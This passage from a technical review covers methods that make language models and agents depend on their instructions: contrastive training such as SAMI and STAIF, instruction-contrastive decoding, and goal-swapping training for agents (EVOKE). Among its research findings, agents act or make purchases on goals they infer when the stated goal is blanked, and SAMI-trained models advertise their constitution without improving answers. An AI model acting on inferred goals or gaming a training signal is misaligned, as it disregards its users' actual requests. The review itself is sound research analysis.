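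Yan and colleagues chose negatives from the same task because, when they used examples from other tasks, the contrastive loss fell quickly and robustness hardly improved. This matches earlier findings that language models already represent different tasks very differently. Negatives from the same task are harder, but the difficulty comes from the input. The results by task fit this reading. CoIN gained 6.3 points on grammar and 5.4 on recognising paraphrases, but only 1.4 on sentiment and 1.7 on judging whether one sentence implies another. The researchers suggest that the loss helps by pushing apart inputs with different answers, such as grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, which would mean it partly trains the model to read the input.

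### What near-miss instructions would change

A near-miss instruction resembles the original but asks for something else. For "She has three cats", the answer to "Does this sentence mention an animal?" is also "yes", while the answer to "Is this sentence a question?" is "no". The table shows the lowest contrastive loss that an instruction-blind encoder can reach with one negative of each kind.

| Negative | Instruction | Input | Output | Lowest loss if blind |
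|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoIN's | same | different | different | about 0 |
| From another task | different | different | different | about 0 |
| Near miss, other answer | different | same | different | about 0 |
| Near miss, same answer | different | same | same | 0.69 |

The blind encoder fails only when the positive and the negative differ in the instruction alone. It then gives both the same representation, so its loss can't fall below log 2. In the other rows, it can use the input or the output to tell them apart.

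Near-miss instructions with different answers would still be valuable because they would also enter the ordinary loss. A model that ignores the instruction can't keep that loss low when the same input has two right answers, depending on the instruction. The ordinary loss also acts directly on the model's choice of answer, whereas CoIN's representation is taken after the model has processed the answer.

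It is hard to tell a rewording from a near miss. "Is this sentence well written?" could count as either. The navigation method that contrasts instructions and trajectories avoided this problem by deliberately constructing both kinds.

### A bound on how much the response reveals

Other objectives train the model so that its response reveals which instruction it received. Suppose someone reads a response and has to pick out the instruction behind it from N candidates, all paired with the same question. Write x for the question, c₁ for the true instruction, c₂ to c_N for the others and y for the response. If the model's own probabilities make the choice, the loss is

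L = −E log [ π(y | x, c₁) / Σₖ π(y | x, cₖ) ]

E is the average over examples. This loss is a form of InfoNCE, which van den Oord, Li and Vinyals introduced in 2018 for learning representations. It gives a lower limit on the conditional mutual information between the response Y and the instruction C:

I(Y; C | X) ≥ log N − L

A blind model gives y the same probability under every candidate, so L is log N and the bound is zero. Since L can't be negative, the bound can't exceed log N, however much information the response carries about the instruction. With four candidates the limit is 1.39 nats, or 2 bits (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits). An instruction that settles eight independent yes-or-no choices carries 8 bits, so certifying them all would take at least 256 candidates. In practice, the loss provides little further training signal once the model can tell the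 candidates apart, so similar candidates are more useful than random ones.

### SAMI

Fränken, Zelikman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Supervised Alignment with Mutual Information*, used this bound to train models without any human preferences or example responses. Their method, SAMI, starts with a language model that writes principles, for example that summaries should be brief, along with the opposite of each. A set of principles forms a constitution, which here serves as the instruction. For each query x, the model in training writes a response y₁ under constitution c₁ and another, y₂, under c₂. The objective for y₁, which training maximises, is the average of two terms:

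log { π(y₁ | x, c₁) / ½[π(y₁ | x, c₁) + π(y₁ | x, c₂)] }

log { π(y₁ | x, c₁) / ½[π(y₁ | x, c₁) + π(y₂ | x, c₁)] }

The upper line uses an instruction-swapped negative, the same response under the other constitution. The lower line uses an output negative, the other response under the same constitution. The objective for y₂ mirrors this one, so SAMI compares the same four cells as IOPO.

A blind model scores exactly zero on the swapped comparison. On the output comparison, any gain it makes on one response is smaller than its loss on the other. If it makes y₁ four times as probable as y₂ under every constitution, it scores 0.47 for y₁ and −0.92 for y₂, an average of −0.22. A model that perfectly matches responses to constitutions scores log 2, or 0.69.

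On 250 helpfulness questions and 250 harmlessness questions, GPT-4 judged which of two answers better fitted the principles. After three rounds of SAMI, Mistral-7B beat its original version 66% of the time on the helpfulness questions and 77% on the harmlessness questions. It beat the developers' instruction-tuned version 54% and 57% of the time, respectively. Another experiment trained Llama-3-70B on fifteen summarisation principles, such as "talk like a pirate". When the model reasoned before summarising, it beat its original version 68% of the time on those principles and 67% on five not used in training.

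The final Mistral-7B model was only six gradient updates away from the pretrained one. This fits the finding by Hewitt and colleagues that pretrained models already encode a good deal of information about which response belongs to which instruction. Fränken and colleagues say that SAMI needs at least a weak initial link of this kind. If the model wrote the same response under both constitutions, there would be no link to strengthen. If it followed each constitution when given the other, the objective would strengthen the mistake, since it rewards responses that show which constitution the model was given, whether or not they follow it.

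Their examples show that training can make a model's constitution easier to guess without improving the answers. When one constitution called for "detailed and insightful" responses, the trained model introduced a pumpkin pie recipe as "a detailed and insightful recipe" but gave nearly the same recipe as before. When asked about pranks with a pen, it began by citing its constitution. Training for too long led to gibberish, which the researchers avoided by taking few steps.

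Before training, the reported bound was 1.27 for helpfulness questions and 1.91 for harmlessness questions. With two constitutions, the bound can be at most 0.69, so the evaluation must have compared more than two or used another scale.

SAMI has also been competitive with preference training. In *An Exploration of Self-Supervised Mutual Information Alignment for Multi-Task Settings* (2024), GPT-4 preferred the SAMI version of Llama-3.1-8B to the DPO version 57.5% of the time when judging by the principles. The researchers first used training responses written by the model itself, as SAMI does, but then switched to responses from a stronger model.

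### ENIGMA

At the Australian Broadcasting Corporation, Seneque, Ho and colleagues (2025) built on SAMI in *ENIGMA*. They trained Gemma-3-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, to reason in line with the broadcaster's editorial principles. The model answered questions with one principle in the prompt and earned a reward for putting its reasoning and its answer inside the right tags. It could earn a small extra reward if the response was more probable under that principle than under two others for the same question. The two other principles served as instruction-swapped negatives. A model that ignores the principle gets the same extra reward for every response, so it learns nothing from that reward.

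The researchers also added a contrastive loss, but its negatives are less demanding. The main text describes keeping the question fixed while changing the principle, but the implementation notes describe comparing each response with the other prompts in the batch, which have their own questions. The model can then match responses to questions and ignore the principles, a shortcut that the batch loss from *The Wisdom of Hindsight* also allows. The researchers chose the batch version because comparing several principles on each question made a training step about ten times slower, while the batch version added at most a fifth to the step time.

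Whatever the models learned from the mixture, the principles affected them only slightly. With three candidate principles, the maximum score is log 3, or about 1.10 nats. The two ENIGMA models scored 0.094 and 0.102, while the better of two models trained without the contrastive parts scored 0.008. A score of 0.1 corresponds to a typical probability of 37% for the true principle, compared with 33% for guessing.

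The two ENIGMA runs differed only in their sets of principles. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, one run raised the score from 38.1% to 50.2% and the other lowered it to 24.0%. Their mutual-information scores were almost equal, so the amount of information responses carried about the principles did not predict truthfulness. The higher score may also reflect caution. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the higher-scoring model replied "I have no comment", which TruthfulQA counts as correct.

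### STAIF

Hong, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *STAIF*, returned to output negatives but used several at once. Their method trains first on soft constraints, such as an encouraging tone, and then uses reinforcement learning on hard constraints that a program can check. In the first stage, a language model writes a response y⁺ that satisfies the whole instruction x. It also writes three worse responses, by answering versions of x with half of the soft constraints removed, all of them removed, or all of them inverted. With r as the DPO reward, the loss is

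−log [ e^(r(x, y⁺)) / ( e^(r(x, y⁺)) + Σᵢ e^(r(x, yᵢ⁻)) ) ]

With one negative, this is the ordinary DPO loss. Hong and colleagues point out that the loss has the same form as InfoNCE and argue that extra negatives tighten the bound on mutual information. That bound assumes the negatives are random draws from the responses the model might give to any instruction. These negatives were written to violate a particular instruction, so the bound is not guaranteed to hold.

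Extra negatives helped. After the first stage alone, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.3% on IFEval with one negative and 79.4% with three, and its score on the harder IFBench rose from 34.0% to 38.4%. Tulu3-8B gained 3.6 points on IFEval and 3.4 on IFBench. The IFBench gains are the better evidence, because the researchers used IFEval to decide when to stop training. All results come from single runs. The three negatives also break the instruction in different ways, so the comparison can't separate the effect of their number from the effect of their variety.

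STAIF does not prevent instruction-blindness by itself, because every comparison keeps the original instruction and each response appears under only one instruction. If most instructions that mention tone ask for an encouraging one, a model can lower the loss by always sounding encouraging. Hong and colleagues produced altered instructions, including versions with every soft constraint inverted, and responses that fit them. They used these responses as negatives but left the altered instructions out of training. If they also trained on the inverted instructions, with the matching responses as the preferred ones, always sounding encouraging would raise the loss on those examples and offset the gain on the originals.

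## Subtracting what the model would say without the instruction

Contrastive training requires retraining the model, but context-contrastive decoding does not. For each token, the developer runs the model with and without the instruction in the prompt, then amplifies the instruction's effect on the scores before choosing the token. Counterfactual Action Guidance does the same with a robot's movements.

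### The formula

Write z_with(y) for the score of token y when the prompt contains the instruction, and z_without(y) for its score when the prompt doesn't. The adjusted score is

z(y) = (1 + a) · z_with(y) − a · z_without(y)

The developer chooses the constant a. At zero the formula gives ordinary decoding, and larger values subtract more of what the model would have written anyway. In probabilities, with c as the instruction and x as the rest of the prompt plus the text so far, the rule becomes

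p_new(y) ∝ p(y | x, c) · [ p(y | x, c) / p(y | x) ]^a

The logarithm of the ratio in brackets is the pointwise mutual information between the instruction and the token, which measures how much more likely the instruction makes that token. If an instruction doubles a token's probability, setting a to 1 doubles its weight again.

Suppose a model has a habitual token and a user has requested a different one.

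| | With instruction | Without instruction | Adjusted, a = 0.5 | Adjusted, a = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Habitual token | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Requested token | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

The instruction raises the requested token's score by one point, but ordinary decoding still picks the habitual token. The two tokens tie when a is 0.5, and when a is 1 the requested token wins by 2.5 to 2.0.

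The same arithmetic applies to the restaurant review, where asking for the opposite label cut the probability of "positive" from 98% to 60%. If "positive" and "negative" are the only options, "negative" becomes the likelier answer when a is above about 0.12, and its probability is 79% when a is 0.5.

As with robots, no value of a has any effect if the scores with and without the instruction are equal. A very weak effect is almost as bad. If the instruction had raised the requested token only from 0.5 to 0.6, a would have to be 14 to produce a tie, and the formula would also magnify every accidental difference between the two runs. It also magnifies mistakes, such as the model misreading the instruction. The method can therefore help a model whose default behaviour outweighs its instruction, but it can't make a model depend on an instruction it ignores.

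### Results from 2023

Image generators used this rule before language models did. In classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans published in 2022, the generator makes one prediction with a caption and one without, and exaggerates the difference. Sanchez and colleagues applied classifier-free guidance to text in 2023. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, groups it with others that raise the scores from a wanted source and subtract those from an unwanted one. The unwanted source can be a weaker model, a model exposed to toxic text, or the same model with part of its prompt missing.

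*Trusting Your Evidence* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2023) introduces context-aware decoding, a version of this method designed for documents. In the paper's example, LLaMA receives a text saying that Argentina won the World Cup in 1978, 1986 and 2022, and is asked how many times Argentina has won. The model answers "Two", partly because its training data is out of date. Subtracting the scores it gives without the text is meant to remove the influence of that outdated data.

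The researchers applied the method to eight models without retraining them. One test, NQ-Swap, replaces the answer in a source passage with a random name, so the right response contradicts what the model remembers. In another, MemoTrap, the model must give a familiar proverb an unfamiliar ending, as in "Write a quote that ends in the word 'early': Better late than". The second run omits the instruction rather than a document, leaving only "Better late than", so its scores reflect the model's habit of finishing with "never". The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for the larger model in each family, with a = 1.

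| Model | MemoTrap, ordinary | MemoTrap, subtracted | NQ-Swap, ordinary | NQ-Swap, subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-30B | 28.4 | 41.0 | 14.7 | 29.0 |
| GPT-Neo-20B | 37.1 | 57.3 | 16.1 | 36.8 |
| LLaMA-30B | 25.8 | 50.6 | 9.6 | 37.7 |
| FLAN-T5-11B | 82.0 | 88.7 | 73.0 | 77.1 |

The first three models had no instruction tuning. FLAN-T5 did, and it scored so much higher without the subtraction that it had much less room to improve. Shi and colleagues report that larger models gain more on these tests, which they show for OPT models from 125 million to 30 billion parameters. In their LLaMA results on MemoTrap, however, the 13B model gained more than the 30B model (33.3 points versus 24.8).

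MemoTrap is also an easy case for this method because the instruction contains the word the model has to produce, and a word generally becomes more likely once it has appeared in the prompt. A request to double an answer doesn't contain the resulting number, so the model has to work out the right token before the subtraction can make it more likely.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Instructive Decoding*, worked only with instructions, and subtracted the scores that the model gives under a corrupted one. Their rule picks the token with the highest value of

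z_with(y) − ε · z_noisy(y)

This makes the same choices as the first formula when a = ε / (1 − ε), because multiplying every score by the same number doesn't change which is highest. They tried four kinds of corruption: deleting and shuffling words, replacing the instruction with random words, omitting it, and adding a misleading order such as "Always respond with the opposite of what you're asked. You never get it right."

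Models were tested on 119 tasks not seen in training, with 100 items each, and scored on how much their answers overlapped with reference answers (Rouge-L, out of 100).

| Model | Ordinary decoding | Subtracting no instruction | Subtracting the opposite instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tk-Instruct, 770M | 41.10 | 41.79 | 42.21 |
| Tk-Instruct, 3B | 45.36 | 46.35 | 46.69 |
| Tk-Instruct, 11B | 46.01 | 47.29 | 47.43 |
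| OpenSNI-7B | 48.05 | 49.04 | 49.47 |

The average gains are small, and leaving the instruction out achieves between 62% and 90% of the gain from using the opposite instruction. Scores on individual tasks can change much more, in either direction. With the opposite instruction, OpenSNI-7B rose from 54.36 to 62.26 on judging whether a question can be answered but fell from 43.33 to 34.56 on word analogies. Developers would need to know in advance whether the method helps on their kind of task.

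Subtracting a response's score under a second instruction compares the same response under two instructions, as instruction-swapped negatives do in training. But Kim and colleagues used the same misleading instruction for every task, rather than a counterfactual one that calls for a specific different answer.

Both papers used models far weaker than today's. The tests on newer models described below all remove documents rather than instructions, so the direct evidence about instructions still comes from 2023.

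### When the context adds nothing

A document can shift a model's scores without giving it any new information, and the formula exaggerates that shift too. Suppose the right answer scores 3.5 without a passage and 3.0 with it, while a wrong answer scores 2.0 without it and 2.6 with it, so the model answers correctly either way. With a = 1, the formula lowers the right answer's score to 2.5 and raises the wrong one's to 3.2, and the model answers incorrectly.

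In *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding*, Tao and Agrawal (2026) asked a model who played Dumbledore after the first actor died, and supplied a passage naming Michael Gambon. The model answered Gambon both with and without the passage, but context-aware decoding changed the answer to Richard Harris, the first actor. They use the term neutral regression for the loss of a right answer when the context is effectively uninformative.

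Shi and colleagues' results contain an early sign of the problem. FLAN-T5-11B fell from 85.5% to 82.5% on the original questions, where the passage had not been altered. They attributed this to the model having trained on that dataset.

*Discerning and Resolving Knowledge Conflicts through Adaptive Decoding with Contextual Information-Entropy Constraint* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) measured the loss by separating questions whose passage conflicted with what the model already knew from those whose passage agreed with it. On Natural Questions, a set of questions with Wikipedia passages, context-aware decoding raised LLaMA2-13B's score from 38.45% to 40.53% when the passage conflicted and lowered it from 73.05% to 67.50% when it agreed. On yes-or-no questions from StrategyQA, the score rose 20.0 points when the passage conflicted and fell 7.2 points when it agreed.

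Whether the method improves the overall score therefore depends on how often conflicts occur. On Natural Questions, the gain of 2.08 points on questions with a conflict and the loss of 5.55 on the others would cancel out if 73% of the questions involved a conflict. The overall scores imply that about 77% did, which is why the method still raised the overall score by 0.3 points. A test made only of conflicts, such as NQ-Swap, can't show the loss.

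The remedy that Yuan and colleagues propose, COIECD, applies the subtraction only to tokens that look like signs of a conflict. They compare each token's surprise given the passage, −log p(y | x, c), with the entropy of the model's prediction without the passage. Earlier work had found that natural text stays within a narrow band of entropy, so they treat a token far outside the expected range as a sign of conflict. With g(y) as the log-probability with the passage minus the log-probability without it, the new score is

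log p(y | x) + a · g(y)  for tokens inside the range

log p(y | x, c) + a · g(y)  for tokens outside it

The researchers set a to 1, so the upper line equals log p(y | x, c), the ordinary score with the passage, and the lower line equals the context-aware decoding score. Tokens that fit therefore get no adjustment, and the others get the full adjustment.

On Natural Questions, COIECD scored 39.88% on questions with a conflict and 72.37% on the rest, so it kept most of the gain and nearly eliminated the loss. Its overall score was 47.42%, against 46.48% for ordinary decoding. It still lost 5.7 points on the StrategyQA questions without a conflict. When the passages came from a search system and were often irrelevant, its lead over ordinary decoding on conflicting questions shrank to 0.04 points (16.84% against 16.80%).

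### Choosing between two predictions

Tao and Agrawal's method, NWCAD, goes further and often doesn't subtract at all. At each token it follows three rules in order:

1. If the predictions with and without the passage are similar, and the one without it is confident, use the prediction without the passage.
2. Otherwise, if the prediction with the passage is at least slightly confident, use that.
3. Otherwise, fall back on a contrastive method.

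Two distributions count as similar if their Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how far apart they are, is at most 0.3. Confidence is the gap in probability between the top two tokens, which must be at least 0.30 in the first rule and 0.05 in the second. If the first rule applies at every step and the model always picks its most likely token, the output is the same as it would have been without the passage.

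The researchers wrote passages that restate the right answer, passages that suggest a plausible wrong one, and passages meant to correct the model on questions it gets wrong. They also ran existing tests, including NQ-Swap and the original Natural Questions. The table gives Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy in per cent, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

| Decoding | Passage restates answer | Passage misleads | Passage helps | NQ-Swap | Natural Questions |
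|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 50.00 | 58.40 | 27.00 | 5.88 | 34.62 |
| Passage, ordinary | 92.80 | 57.80 | 82.80 | 64.75 | 77.25 |
| Context-aware decoding | 67.60 | 29.80 | 76.56 | 71.00 | 52.25 |
| NWCAD | 94.40 | 62.20 | 90.21 | 73.00 | 78.88 |

Context-aware decoding helped on the swapped answers, the case it was designed for, but made results much worse on all the other tests. On ordinary Natural Questions, it lowered the score by 25 points. NWCAD avoided these losses, but it beat ordinary decoding with the passage by only 1.6 points on the first and last tests. Its lead on the first test looks much larger in the paper's main results, at 85.42% against 69.68%, but those count only exact matches with the reference answer, so much of the difference must come from how the answers were worded.

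Some of the paper's figures are unreliable. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy with misleading passages is 66.0% in one table and 31% in another, which covers a sample of 100 questions. The researchers also chose their thresholds on the same questions they later used for testing, though only with the 8B model.

The fallback handled only 1% to 2% of tokens. When the researchers replaced it with the ordinary prediction given the passage, accuracy stayed within a point on all four tests. So for documents, almost all of the benefit came from choosing between the two predictions rather than subtracting one from the other.

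That result can't simply carry over to instructions. In the worked example, the habitual token is the most likely one with or without the instruction, so choosing either prediction gives the habitual answer, and only the subtraction gives the requested one. NWCAD would discard the instruction under its first rule, because the two predictions have a divergence of about 0.02 and the one without the instruction is confident. The same rule applies to the restaurant review, even though the instruction cut the probability of "positive" by 38 points there. A small shift in the scores suggests that a document is irrelevant, but with an instruction it may mean that the request affected the model too little to override its default behaviour.

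A rule for instructions would have to start from the prompt instead. When the user asks for something unusual, a small shift is a reason to subtract more, but when the request is ordinary, the default behaviour already satisfies it and subtracting can only do harm. The requests for tuning such a rule could come from the paired-instruction tests described earlier, because those tests mark which answers should differ from the default.

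### Replications and cost

In *Context-aware Decoding Reduces Hallucination in Query-focused Summarization*, Xu (2023) reran the method on eight models and largely confirmed its gains on documents. On news articles, a classifier that checks summaries against their source gave better scores for six of the eight models on one dataset and all eight on the other. When the summaries had to answer questions from medical research papers, raising a from 0 to 0.5 lifted the average faithfulness score from 89.1 to 93.3 but lowered the overlap with human-written answers from 24.0 to 23.1. Xu suggests this is because the human-written answers are more loosely worded, so sticking closely to the source moves the text away from them.

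*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (He, Yen and colleagues, 2025) tested a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on 948 ambiguous questions, each with five retrieved passages. Context-aware decoding raised the share of correct answers the model included from 52.5% to 56.2%. The researchers' retrained version of the model reached 61.5% without subtraction.

For retraining, He and colleagues took a set of facts and a response that used them, randomly deleted some of the facts, and had the model write a second response from the rest. The two sets of facts and two responses form the four cells of input-output preference optimisation, with facts in place of instructions. But He and colleagues trained on only one of the two contexts, chosen according to which response seemed to answer the request better. The retrained model had also been trained on similar question-answering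 data beforehand, so its five-point lead over decoding doesn't measure the effect of the pairs alone.

The second run also takes time. Xu measured 0.042 seconds per token for ordinary decoding and 0.077 with the subtraction, an increase of 83%. Running both in one batch would be faster but would take more memory. The second run processes only what remains of the prompt, which is little if a long document was removed and a short question is left, but if only a short instruction was removed, the model has to process the rest of a long prompt twice. Tao and Agrawal's rules also need the second run, because they choose between the two predictions.

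Developers also need the model's scores for its whole vocabulary. Tao and Agrawal couldn't run any of the contrastive methods on GPT-5 mini or GPT-5.2 because OpenAI doesn't provide those scores. They could only compare the models' answers with and without passages, and found that adding a passage sometimes turned a correct answer into a wrong one in these models too.

### Writing training data with the contrast

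A developer can pay for the extra run once, by using the subtraction to write training examples. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, did something close to this. Their method, CoDIT, gives the same instruction to a tuned model and to the version of it from before tuning, and picks the token with the highest value of

log p_tuned(y | x) − log p_base(y | x)

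A pure difference like this favours absurd tokens. A token with a probability of 0.001 under the tuned model and 0.000001 under the base model would score higher than a sensible token that is likely under both. The researchers therefore allow only tokens whose probability under the tuned model is at least a fixed fraction of that of the most likely token.

The researchers used three tuned models to answer 250,333 requests from real chat logs, then trained three smaller or untuned models on the answers. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers a model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, models trained on the new data beat those trained on answers written the ordinary way in all nine combinations of answering model and trained model, by an average of five points. After a correction for answer length, they won in eight. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn conversations, they won in only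 five. Another model rated the two sets of training answers about equal in quality, so the researchers conclude that the gain comes from passing on instruction-following ability.

Their evidence also fits another reading. If tuning only multiplied the base model's probabilities by g(y), the boost for answer-like text in Hewitt and colleagues' account, the difference CoDIT computes would be log g(y) plus a constant. CoDIT would then amplify the tuned model's general manner of answering, and the restriction to plausible tokens would keep the answers on topic. General chat benchmarks reward that manner, while *Inverse IFEval* tests whether a model can drop it when asked. Ichinose and colleagues didn't test such requests. To write data that strengthens the model's dependence on its instruction, a developer would have to subtract the tuned model's own scores without the instruction.

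### What plays the part of the habit

For a robot, the developer subtracts the movement the policy would predict from the camera image alone, and the habit is whatever the demonstrations showed in that scene. For a language model, the developer subtracts the token scores the model would give without the instruction, and the habit can be a remembered fact, a proverb or a style learned in tuning. The two formulas are identical when the guidance strength ω equals 1 + a.

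Subtraction fits the theory better for text than for movements. When Fang and colleagues subtract movements, the resulting movement may end between two cups and reach neither. A language model assigns each token its own probability, so subtraction can shift probability from one token to another without blending them.

Removing the instruction is easier with robots, however, because a policy trained on a scene can still act on the camera image. With many requests to a language model, nothing remains once the instruction is removed. If a user asks for a physique guide without lists and the developer removes the whole request, the second run is unlikely to mention exercise, so the subtraction boosts every word about exercise as well as the avoidance of lists. To isolate the model's habit of writing lists, the developer has to remove only "without lists". It is obvious which words to remove in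 MemoTrap, but in a long system prompt with dozens of rules, someone has to choose them and perhaps run the model again for each rule.

The two methods share a weakness that comes from taking many steps. A robot arm's position can make its instruction redundant, and the words a language model has generated so far can do the same, because the model reads them both with and without the instruction. Once a response has opened with a bullet point, both predictions will probably continue the list, leaving little difference to amplify. The subtraction therefore has to take effect at the first token where the model's habit and the instruction call for different outputs.

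## Changing the goal while the situation stays fixed in language-model agents

A language-model agent works in a loop. It reads a goal, a record of its past actions and their results, and often a list of available actions, then writes its next action. Halfway through a task, the agent can often infer the goal from this record, much as a robot can from the position of its arm. The agent can then continue without using the goal it was given, and a developer who only counts completed tasks won't notice.

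Most tests that change the goal while keeping the situation fixed use text simulators. In ALFWorld, an agent does household chores by writing commands such as "go to fridge 1". In ScienceWorld, it runs simple experiments, and in WebShop, it buys things from a mock online shop.

### Agents with no goal, or a different one

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, took 400 half-finished tasks from the three simulators and replaced the goal with "xxxx", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. They told the models they could ask a clarifying question. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81.3% of its responses in ALFWorld, 36.7% in ScienceWorld and 94.6% in WebShop. Three Qwen models each acted in at least 88% of responses in every simulator.

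Acting without a goal isn't always a mistake, since some actions, such as opening a cupboard, could serve many goals. But the models acted most readily when the record suggested a specific next step. In ALFWorld, GPT-5.6-Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was specific, such as after it had carried an object to a closed safe, and in 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. Some of these steps were final. After clicking "grey" on a page selling curtains, Qwen3.5-Plus wrote that the goal was not stated, reasoned that it must have wanted grey or it would not have clicked it, and bought the curtains.

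Blanking the goal reveals an agent's default behaviour, but not whether a readable goal would have overridden it. To test this, Liu and colleagues collected 458 states and gave each a new, achievable goal for which the recorded next action was wrong. They then fine-tuned seven open models on successful runs and counted how often each still chose the recorded action. In ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B did so in 2.6% of responses before tuning, 11.1% after 20 updates and 42.9% after 800. The rate rose over training in 20 of the 21 combinations of model and simulator.

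Part of that rise probably comes from tuned models being more competent. An untuned model also avoids the recorded action when it writes something unreadable or does something unrelated, so its low rate doesn't mean it was following the new goal. Models trained on demonstrations that restate the task before each action give more direct evidence that a model can ignore the new goal. One restated the new task correctly, "put two cellphone in safe", and then put the phone in a drawer.

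An agent can also adopt a goal that nobody gave it. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a game in which an agent needs a key to open a door, and a variant in which the key is useless. In the variant, the agent still collected the key in 17% of runs, perhaps because keys usually matter in games.

### How EVOKE changes the goal

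Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVOKE*, seem to have made the most direct test of the navigation remedy in text agents. They argue that ordinary training attaches only one goal to each situation. In their example, an agent on a checkout page should place the order if its goal is to buy now, but return to the cart if its goal is to revise the selection. An agent that reached this page in training only to buy could learn to place the order whatever its goal.

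They first train a policy by imitation on 16,247 steps from successful runs, then repeat the following loop:

1. Run the policy in training games and save some of the states it reaches, including ones where it is going wrong.
2. Have a second language model, Qwen2.5-72B, propose other goals for each saved state. Keep those that the simulator can check and that the agent could still achieve.
3. Return to the saved state and try out candidate actions, with a few further steps where the effect isn't clear at once.
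4. Have the second model read what happened and label each action as advancing the goal, worse or uncertain. Discard the uncertain ones.
5. Train the policy to rank the advancing actions above the worse ones, starting with the wrong actions that it currently rates highest.

Step 3 is the main advantage over CAST, which had to infer the action for a new instruction from a recorded image. A text simulator can return to the same moment and try an action, so there is no need to guess what it would do. Step 5 selects the tempting mistakes. For example, if the goal is to put a clean cup on the table and the agent is holding a dirty one, it should go to the sink, and the mistake to train against is putting the cup straight on the table.

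Guo and colleagues ran two rounds, which produced 767 states and 1,482 state-goal pairs, so a typical state had its original goal and one other. They also deleted the original task from the record because it would have contradicted the new goal.

The loss scores an action a by r(a), the average log-probability of its tokens given the goal and the record. With p ranging over the advancing actions and n over the worse ones, the loss for one goal is

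L = −log [ Σₚ e^r(p) / ( Σₚ e^r(p) + Σₙ e^r(n) ) ] − ¼ · mean over p, n of log σ( r(p) − r(n) )

The first term falls as the total weight on the actions that advance the goal rises, so several actions can be right at once. The second term separates each right action from each wrong one.

Both terms compare actions under a single goal, so the wrong actions are output negatives. The policy is forced to use the goal only because the same state appears again with a different goal. Suppose a policy rates placing the order 2 points above returning to the cart, whatever the goal. Its loss is 0.16 when the goal is to buy and 2.66 when the goal is to revise. A policy that ignores the goal does best by rating the two actions equally, which gives a total loss of 1.73 across both goals, whereas a policy that uses the goal can bring the total close to zero. DPO on IOPO's paired data forces the policy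 to use the goal in the same way.

### New goals, ranking, or both

To find out which part of the method mattered, Guo and colleagues trained several versions of Qwen2.5-3B and tested them on 134 ALFWorld games in unfamiliar rooms. Two versions used the ranking loss with only the original goals, and one of these was trained for as many updates as the full method. A third used all the new goals but was trained only to imitate the right actions.

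They also built a paired-instruction test from the same games, with 812 pairs of goals. Both goals in a pair share the same state, record and available actions, but no action is right for both. The model scores every available action, and its top choice counts as its answer. Random choice gets 0.3% of pairs right. The table gives the results in per cent. Some figures in the last two columns were calculated from the differences that Guo and colleagues report.

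| Training after the first stage | New goals | Unseen games won | Goal pairs right | Choices that fit the other goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 60.4 | 19.5 | 23.3 |
| Ranking | no | 82.8 | – | – |
| Ranking, matched updates | no | 85.9 | 24.4 | 13.3 |
| Imitation | yes | 84.3 | 43.6 | 10.7 |
| EVOKE (ranking) | yes | 91.8 | 46.8 | 6.4 |

Adding new goals with plain imitation did no better than ranking without new goals, with the two versions about two wins apart. Combining new goals with ranking won about eight more games than ranking alone with matched updates (95% confidence interval for the gap: 1.3 to 9.5 points). Ranking the original goals at states from the policy's own runs accounted for 25.5 points of the 31.4-point gain over 60.4%, so most of the improvement needed no new goals. In a separate experiment with a fixed amount of training data, replacing half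 of the original goals with new ones raised success from 78.8% to 84.5%.

The starting policy chose correctly in about 55% of single decisions but got both goals right in only 19.5% of goal pairs. In about 72% of pairs it was right for exactly one goal, as a policy that acted on the situation and ignored the goal would be. In over half of its errors, it chose the action that suited the other goal. Ranking without new goals cut such errors from 23.3% to 13.3% of choices but raised the share of pairs with both goals right by only about five points. Adding new goals more than doubled that share, even with plain imitation.

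A policy could win 85.9% of unfamiliar games while getting both goals right in only a quarter of the pairs. Each game gives one goal, and much of winning is issuing valid commands and avoiding loops. Ranking without new goals cut invalid commands from 11.9 to 4.2 per game. A developer who looked only at games won would have missed most of the new goals' effect on how the agent chooses. The full method still failed on more than half of the pairs.

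Success on unseen games depended heavily on the wrong actions used in training. It was 91.8% when the researchers ranked the right actions against the wrong actions the policy favoured, 79.9% when they used actions that suited the other goals, and 74.6% when they used random wrong actions. The 79.9% was also below the result of ranking with no new goals. Training against actions that suit another goal probably doesn't correct the agent's other mistakes, such as revisiting a room, even though it is the obvious way to make the agent depend on its goal.

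### Did the agent already know what its actions do?

Guo and colleagues say the gain comes from drawing out knowledge the model already had. They tested this with linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal state. Before each action ran, a probe tried to predict its result, such as whether the agent would end up holding the object or the object would be clean. When the same command had different results at different times, probes on untuned Qwen2.5-3B were right at least 97.7% of the time. Probes given only the words of the command did no better than chance. Probes on a network with random weights reached 65% and 68% on two of the five results.

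Tuning barely changed these probe scores, so the starting policy lost its games for some reason other than a lack of this information. The experiment doesn't show that the trained policy uses this information. A policy could learn which kinds of action go with which kinds of goal without working out the results of those actions, and its probe scores would look the same.

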